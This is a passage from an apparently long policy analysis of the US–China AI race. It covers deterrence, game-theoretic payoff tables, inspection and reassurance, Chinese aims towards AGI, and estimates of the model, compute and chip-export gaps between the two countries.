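They also worry that milder forms of sabotage, such as hacking, will stop working. AI companies might use thousands of AI agents to find and fix their own security flaws. Cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces. If hacking failed, a government would have to choose between firing missiles and letting its rival continue.

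Despite these problems, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence. A race also carries a risk of nuclear war, and they cannot tell which risk is greater. A few years of delay would help if researchers and diplomats used them well.

Other writers prefer strategies that rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on surviving the transition, whoever is ahead and however fast AI develops. They recommend making the AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against AI-enabled forces. These measures would make a rival's lead less frightening, and so give the United States less reason to race or attack.

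### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Many people who dislike the race still consider it inevitable because they think it is a prisoner's dilemma. In this problem from game theory, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies it to the United States and China. According to RAND's summary, each country could race because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge, or both could decide that the dangers of speed outweigh the benefit of being first and cooperate to manage those dangers.

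A race is a prisoner's dilemma only if each country prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, mutual restraint to a mutual race, and a mutual race to holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum build their case in four steps, starting from this order and changing one of the values at each later step. The table gives their values for each country. The last column shows how likely a country must think its rival is to hold back before holding back becomes the better choice.

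| Assumptions | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| A race is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100 per cent |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33 per cent |

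To find the last figure, let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 5*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one third.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant choice at the third step. But with the values they use there, a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if its rival races. The dangers of racing are therefore not enough to make their case. It also depends on the fourth step, in which they raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation could reduce the dangers of AI and the risk of war.

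At the fourth step the problem becomes what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Each country would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do so, and would race only out of fear. Katzke and Futerman assign a value of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to both countries racing and 0 to holding back alone. With these values, a country needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will hold back to do the same, which is why they think even imperfect inspections could support an agreement.

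This result depends heavily on how bad it is to hold back alone. If that outcome were worth −20 instead of 0, the confidence needed would rise from 11 to 72 per cent. Someone who thinks that Chinese domination would be far worse than a dangerous race could accept all of this reasoning and still demand very strict inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so none of these percentages is a forecast.

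Other writers also think the order can change. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts AI with nuclear arms races, which it describes as true prisoner's dilemmas. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that cooperation could become possible once a model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

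Repetition can also make cooperation possible in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because a player who cheats can expect punishment in later rounds. With the values in the first row of the table, restraint can last if each country sees at least a 50 per cent chance of another round and will race in every later round once the other cheats. But repetition helps least in the case that worries both sides most, where one gains a decisive advantage, because the loser could no longer punish the winner.

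### The careless rival and the problem of inspection

The most common reply to these arguments is that American restraint would give the lead to someone less careful. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing makes sense. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would reverse the decision. A serious risk of Chinese attack, which the example leaves out, might also reverse it.

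Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what the United States should do if it were certain that China would race regardless. They argue that no government has that certainty, partly because China does not yet appear to be racing, and that American restraint would make a Chinese race less likely. This is reasonable for now, but it would give little guidance to a president whose intelligence agencies had just found a secret Chinese project.

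Inspection is difficult because a country has to reveal enough to prove it is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it exposes its military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare. In later work with Tristan Volpe, Vaynman argues that agreements are most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology has not spread through the economy and the armed forces.

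General AI fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because satellites could see the huge data centres it would need and nobody would be using the system yet. They assume the project would be separate from ordinary business. But the American companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public and are beginning to use them to speed up their own research. An inspector could easily find the data centre but not know whether the next training run would produce a better product or something much more dangerous.

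Treaties, like MAIM, would weaken if training spread to smaller sites. Rendall and his co-authors expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Treaties would also be hard to enforce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that, beyond severe economic sanctions, few people have proposed concrete ways to punish a major power for cheating.

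### Reassuring a rival

The United States could also try to convince China that it would not use an advantage to threaten the Chinese state's survival. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint, although the United States could still develop powerful AI under it. They argue that restraint would serve American interests by making preventive war less likely, and note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

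A promise of this kind is hard to believe for two reasons. First, the penalty for breaking it might matter less as the country grows more powerful. If AI made the American economy fourteen times larger in a decade, a penalty worth 5 per cent of today's output would be worth less than half a per cent of output by the end. Second, the government's intentions might change, because a new president could take office or the existing one could become more ambitious once domination was possible.

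Public promises are the simplest way to discourage betrayal, since a leader who breaks one loses credibility. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if the United States gained from it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible. These include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, using hardware to keep models from having certain capabilities, and changing who can authorise war. China would want evidence that the United States could not quietly reverse these changes, which again raises the problem of inspection.

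Even partial reassurance could help. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to gain it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use that advantage against them. They would put the overall danger at about 12 per cent. If reassurance halved the last probability, the danger would fall to about 6 per cent, which might be low enough to make a preventive war unattractive.

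Any effort to reassure China would also have to include American companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by a private company, Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. Talk of an "eternal 1991" from the head of a leading AI company could therefore alarm Beijing even if the White House never adopted the idea.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Talks can reduce misunderstandings, but they do little to bind either government, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise could outweigh a threat to a country's survival. RAND researchers expect that at least some cooperation would leave both countries better able to avoid disaster, and that achieving it will take deliberate diplomacy. Rendall and his co-authors think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if more ambitious agreements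 failed. Such research would make whoever built superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it, and neither country would have to inspect the other's data centres.

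## Whether the United States and China are in the same race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think American restraint would make China less likely to race, but that can only be true if China has not already started. Most American officials assume it has. The assumption is hard to test because these officials disagree about what the two countries are racing towards.

### How the competition came to be called a race

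In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two months later President Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites both as part of growing rhetoric about an AI "arms race". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that a defence consultancy and a Washington think tank placed a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race.

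Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China, wrote in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that China had a "Sputnik moment", like the American shock at the Soviet satellite of 1957, when AlphaGo beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie in May 2017. The State Council's plan followed within two months. In a 2020 paper, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, used the same comparison to warn Americans that China might overtake the United States within a decade, in a race that Americans could and must win. Both accounts were largely about using AI. Lee thought an age of discovery was giving way to an age of implementation, and Allison and Schmidt feared that China would pull ahead in applying the technology.

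The space race had a finish line only because President Kennedy chose one. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, but the United States made the Moon the goal that counted and won by landing there first. The prize was mostly prestige, and the Soviet Union remained a nuclear superpower. If AI is like this, losing would be embarrassing and perhaps expensive, but the loser could still defend itself.

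Under President Biden, a general American concern about the misuse of advanced AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into a concern that China might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages", as the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. The congressional commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 implied that the advantage would be enormous. In a race like the Manhattan Project, the first country to build a working device wins, and the device could decide a war.

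The original Manhattan Project is an odd model for a race, however. The Americans began it because they feared a German bomb, but in 1942 Germany gave up any serious attempt to build one during the war. Allied investigators discovered this only in late 1944, and the Americans continued the project even then.

President Trump announced his AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 (Glickman, Kak and Myers West, *The Great AI Grift*, 2026). Its title includes "Winning the Race", and its first line is about a race for global dominance. In Foreign Affairs, Kahl objected that Washington was treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. But David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "consolidates around the American tech stack", meaning American chips, models and software (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). Competition for a market has no finish line, because one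 country can hold 60 per cent of it this year and 40 per cent the next. Companies from both countries can also make money.

Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. So within eight months of the commission's report, the official American goal had changed from building AGI to selling AI.

### Who gains from calling it a race

In a paper, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and two others argue that American technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China to win government contracts and avoid regulation. Liu's Transformer article draws on that paper.

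In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The chief executive of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, warned Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

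In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and invoked it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in Google's comments.

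The companies clearly used the story, but it is harder to show that the story changed what governments did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, for example, but his stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

The companies also disagree about what winning requires. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that selling advanced chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepts controls on the most advanced chips but sees an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. Each position suits the speaker's company, since AMD sells chips and Anthropic's Chinese competitors need them.

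A self-serving claim can still be true, so it should be checked against the evidence. Some people who talk of a race also don't sell AI. In AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, the congressman John Moolenaar calls it essential for the United States to keep "a decisive lead". The critics have connections of their own. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder also paid for two research groups that, by her account, helped shape Biden's chip policy.

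Amadori and colleagues quote a 2025 paper in which Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, calling the race for global dominance largely a fiction and describing the real race to AGI as one between American companies. Whether he is right depends on what people in China are trying to do, so evidence about lobbying in Washington cannot settle the question.

### What the Chinese government wants

Official Chinese plans give AI a very high priority but AGI a low one. According to Transformer, the AI Plus plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and even this may not refer to AGI, because the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026) reports that the party's Central Committee listed AI built into robots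 and other machines among the new drivers of growth for the five-year plan, alongside quantum technology, fusion energy and 6G networks.

Xi Jinping's own statements are similar. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* reports that in January 2026 he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and wanted a whole-of-nation effort. But he warned provincial governments against reckless spending, which had already left some state data centres with unused computing power. In a July speech in Shanghai, covered by Meta.mk's *Си ја гледа Кина како лидер на новиот глобален поредок*, he compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, promoted open-source models and called for safeguards against losing control of AI.

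A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would probably worry less about idle chips and be slower to let its companies release their best models for free. The second point is weaker, because free Chinese models also take customers from American companies that charge for theirs.

Chan (2026), a specialist on Chinese technology at Brookings, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. On the Brookings podcast, he called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are convinced AI will transform the economy but are much less interested in a machine that can match people at everything. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, agreed that the Chinese government was pursuing applications, but he thought the idea of a race was more deeply rooted in China than in the United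 States, where politicians often use it to justify policies after the fact. American Affairs also describes Beijing's desire for international leadership as beyond dispute, but argues that Beijing measures success differently. China may therefore be racing hard towards a goal other than AGI.

China's actions mostly fit this description. The government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, which Liu considers necessary for a serious state project to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that there is not yet as much secrecy as there was in the nuclear arms race. This may be changing. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. According to Meta.mk, Reuters also reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading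 models.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Jacob Stokes's longer assessment, *Superpowers and AGI*, in August 2026. Stokes applies four interpretations to Chinese policy and finds it a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never become one. Stokes also doubts that building AGI would be enough to make either country dominant.

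A stronger sign of change came in November, when an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on the danger in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The article does not call for slowing down, but it does suggest that people close to the leadership take an intelligence explosion seriously. That belief could lead Beijing either to race or to seek an agreement, and the article is consistent with both.

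### What Chinese companies want

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called AGI the company's destination in a 2024 interview. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it a stage on the way to superintelligence. More recently, according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu has said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Overall, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu seems to be an exception.

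Chinese AI companies spend little by American standards. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Chan told Brookings that American companies might together spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing in 2027.

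But low spending could mean either that Chinese companies do not want to race or that they cannot. Liang said in the same interview that his problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer chips and less capital, it would not make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale. If a lack of advanced chips is holding them back, they might compete much harder for AGI once they have them.

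Some Chinese researchers are also taking a different approach to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If they are right, some of China's spending on robots is also spending on AGI, and an American analyst who counted only large data centres would miss it.

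The Chinese government could also enter the race later, without having planned to, if a company such as DeepSeek came close to AGI. The Communist Party could take control of the work more easily than Washington could take over an American laboratory, because Chinese companies have less freedom to refuse.

### Other ways to describe the contest

If the two countries want different things, there may be several races rather than one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts China's several races with the American obsession with AGI, and Chan says Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Graylin sees a race to innovate and build widely used platforms, with room for several winners, and thinks American officials are wrong to treat it as an arms race.

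A second group of writers expects a long rivalry with no finish line. *Tech Edge* (Girishankar et al., 2026) calls it a "long game" that no single breakthrough will win. *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan, 2026) compares it to the rivalry between Athens and Sparta, whose navies constantly innovated to outperform each other. But that rivalry ended with the destruction of the Athenian fleet, so one side can still lose even if there is no finish line.

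Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that AI development also differs from a race because a leader that speeds up often helps its competitors catch up. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

The contest also looks like an ordinary commercial rivalry in some respects. Phenomenal World (2025) describes exporting American chips, data storage and models as the Trump administration's new priority. Edelman says companies tell him privately that they are uneasy about Chinese open models but will use them anyway, because they cost 5 per cent as much as American ones. On this view, selling a chip to China is a small gain for the United States, although in an arms race the same sale would help its enemy.

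These descriptions would all become less accurate if one country made a breakthrough that others could not copy. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers this unlikely, partly because Chinese laboratories tend to follow American ones within months. But it accepts that some forms of self-improving AI would be such a breakthrough.

### Planning without knowing the answer

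Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who previously built AI systems for the government, suggest that Washington plan for several possibilities at once. Foreign Affairs published their article, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on 27 January 2026 (Observatorio Global UDLAP, 2026; reprinted in full in Kritik Bakis, 2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay limited and uneven, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is truly racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

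| How far AI goes | Catching up | Is China racing? | What Washington might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten chip controls to the limit and explore mutual restraint |
| Superintelligence | Hard | No | Guard its secrets, slow down for safety and win other countries' trust |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Keep up with the frontier and build defences against AI-enabled attacks |
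| Superintelligence | Easy | No | Hold back, or use a brief lead to block others or strengthen defences |
| Limited, uneven AI | Hard | Yes | Fund research and manufacturing for the long term, and keep chip controls |
| Limited, uneven AI | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the benefits |
| Limited, uneven AI | Easy | Yes | Help to finance American systems abroad, and expect less from chip controls |
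| Limited, uneven AI | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the default for global industry |

China's aims change the recommended policy most when superintelligence is possible and hard to copy. In that case, Washington might need an emergency programme if China is racing, but could safely slow down if it is not. When AI is limited and easy to copy, the United States would mainly try to spread its own systems whatever China did.

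Suppose an official sees a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence, a 50 per cent chance that it would be hard to copy and a 20 per cent chance that China is racing. If the three were independent, the most dangerous world, in the first row, would have a 5 per cent chance. If new evidence raised the last estimate to 60 per cent, the chance of that world would triple to 15 per cent.

In practice the answers affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China would probably start racing overnight. The situation in the second row of the table might therefore last only until American success became visible, and the evidence that China is not racing today is a poor guide to what it would do then. American policy can also change Chinese aims. When the Action Plan came out during an AI conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant said that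 its opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to decide which scenario is most likely, test each policy against it, and then protect the country against the worst alternatives. Stokes's recommendations at CNAS are an example. He doubts that AGI is Beijing's main aim, but he wants Washington to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing it, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. These preparations would be useful if China did race to build AGI, but they would also give Beijing another reason to start if it learned of them.

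Sullivan and Feldman also ask which policies Washington could reverse if it turned out to be wrong. By that test, refusing to sell China a chip looks safer than selling it, because the government can approve a sale later but cannot recall a chip that a Chinese company already owns. But Chan warns that export controls give Beijing a strong reason to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on the United States. Once China had one, lifting the controls would not make it dependent on American chips again.

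## How large the American lead is and how quickly it closes

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the best American models while using a small fraction of the computing power. American companies are ahead in models and much further ahead in chips, while China has more electricity and has educated a large share of the world's AI researchers. The lead in models determines what each country can do with AI today, and chips, electricity and researchers help to predict whether that lead will last.

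### Models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score and checks how long ago an American model reached the same level as a Chinese one. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, makes a similar comparison using its own tests, some of them private. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only skill in cyberattacks. Epoch now has a cyber index too, which it describes in *Open-weight models*.

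| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
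| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Closed models are those whose developers keep the trained parameters private. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so people often use the gap between open and closed models to estimate the gap between the two countries.

The evidence is mixed on whether the American lead is shrinking. AISI found that the cyber gap, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. But Epoch found a lag of four months, slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of coding. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag might be growing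 to nine months.

### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers differ on what counts as catching up. For its four-month estimate, Epoch counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model unless the closed model's score was higher by more than statistical error could explain. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average score gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

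The estimated size of the American lead depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one university mathematics contest, but on a partly private test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solved half the time.

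Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, which makes those models look better than they are at unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap. People who run these tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a poorly configured host can make a model perform worse.

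Companies also release models at intervals, so there is seldom an American model with the same score as a new Chinese one. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind the January model and four months behind the May model. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 105 in March, which would put the Chinese model six months behind. scaling01 prefers this kind of smoothing in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The gap also looks smallest just after a Chinese launch and largest just after an American one.

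A lead measured in percentages is harder to interpret than one measured in months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, put the gap at around 3 per cent. Seven weeks later the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American model scored 65, a shortfall of 28 per cent. New American models and a change in that index's method explain part of the difference, but each percentage also depends on how its scale is built.

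Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March, using ratings based on people's votes between two anonymous answers. These ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing how often people preferred the American model.

None of these estimates compares unreleased American models with unreleased Chinese ones. Outside researchers can rarely test a model before its developer offers access, and a company or an intelligence agency may have good reasons to hide what it has. ChinaTalk thinks American companies often hold their best models for months while Chinese companies release theirs quickly, so it adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate. If American companies wait three months to release a finished model and Chinese companies wait one, a seven-month gap between releases means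 a nine-month gap between finished models. If a Chinese company were secretly holding back its best model, the correction would shorten the gap instead.

### Chips, electricity and talent

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Kahl's figures gave a ratio of about seven, but they covered all the compute that each country's companies control, not just the leading laboratories' share.

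IFP estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling would add a little over three months if all of them had the same effect. China would then have to double its laboratories' compute to gain about three months on the United States, while American companies were also adding chips. Doubling American compute would likewise add only about three months to the lead.

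China's own chips are still far less powerful than American ones. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin performs 25 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at one common level of numerical precision. Rubin also has twice the memory and can read from it about five times as fast. China could make up some of the difference by linking large numbers of weaker chips, if it could manufacture enough of them and adapt its software.

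China has the advantage in electricity. It used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration, roughly two and a half times American consumption. Cheap power makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of them. An H200 draws at most about 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need 420 megawatts before cooling, which is less than half the output of a large nuclear reactor and easily within China's capacity. Qian criticises Americans for mistaking China's resources for useful capabilities, and electricity without enough chips to use it is a good example. Electricity would matter more if China solved its chip problem while American companies were still waiting for grid connections.

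It is harder to say who leads in talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more of them now stay there to work. ChinaTalk thinks American laboratories probably still have the best people. These laboratories can also run more experiments, so an equally able researcher may learn faster there. The United States also has an advantage in money, because China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

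### How followers catch up

If compute alone would put the United States 13 months ahead, Chinese companies must be making up part of that lead in other ways. IFP estimates that distillation (training on a rival's outputs) cuts it by about half. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain more than this in total, because they have several other ways to learn.

Published research is the cheapest way for a follower to catch up. From a paper or blog post, a follower can learn which idea worked and avoid paying to test the ones that failed. Training materials also fall in price. In ChinaTalk's example, a laboratory that waits a few months buys the same data and practice tasks for a tenth of the price.

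Hiring transfers knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI. Ideas also spread informally between researchers who know one another, and export controls and secure data centres do little to stop this.

Distillation requires access to the rival's model. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with Claude, attributing about 13 million to MiniMax, whose campaign focused on coding. In September it described an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges. These are Anthropic's own figures, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

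American companies have since made copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide most of their models' step-by-step reasoning and try to detect people who are harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. And a coding model must show the changes it makes to a user's files, so a rival can still copy what it did and test whether the code works.

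Theft could close the gap much faster. A country that stole a model's trained weights would have the same model at once, but would still need chips to run it and researchers to build the next one. Stolen designs are less complete than weights but still useful. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China.

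Chinese researchers also make their own discoveries, especially in getting more from fewer chips. ChinaTalk doubts that these discoveries explain how they stay close behind, because American companies can adopt the same methods and run them on more hardware. A laboratory short of compute has more reason to save it, but it can run fewer experiments.

### What export controls have done

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and its rules on Nvidia's H200 chip have changed twice within a year. After President Trump agreed to allow sales in December 2025, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, an outside laboratory in the United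 States had to test the chips, and the US government took a 25 per cent tariff.

By 11 May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested, the Associated Press reported in *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent received permission for 150,000, although the Pentagon already listed it as a company with military links, according to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

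Few of the chips reached Chinese data centres. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese processors and withheld permission for large imports, which left about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to late October, but stopped selling them in November without giving a reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). So few chips arrived that the episode gives little evidence of how large sales would have affected Chinese AI.

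Chinese companies could also get compute by renting advanced American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. On 16 November Washington barred sales of such chips to foreign data centres that would serve Chinese customers remotely. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies thought this could cut Nvidia's revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Four quarters of licensed sales at the autumn rate would come to less than $10 billion, so renting abroad was probably a much more important source of compute than licensed purchases. Nvidia expects to sell the chips to other customers instead.

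Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary enormously. A 2025 CNAS report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. Several hundred thousand chips could supply several large training projects, while 10,000 would hardly matter.

Early signs suggest that losing rented compute is hurting Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's processors, which takes engineers away from other work. However, the November rule cannot explain why Chinese models were already further behind that month, because their developers had trained them earlier. New American releases, better defences against distillation and the revised index all came at about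 the same time.

Graylin objects that the gap shrank while Washington was tightening controls, but Chinese companies could still rent chips and copy outputs during those years, so the models may have converged in spite of the controls. His latest figure for the gap, two or three months, is also lower than any in Epoch's comparison of the two countries. The better test will come in 2027, when Chinese companies release models trained under the new rule.

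### What a lag is worth

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while later estimates from AISI and Anthropic are close to four months. The ratio of the leader's task length to the follower's is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time.

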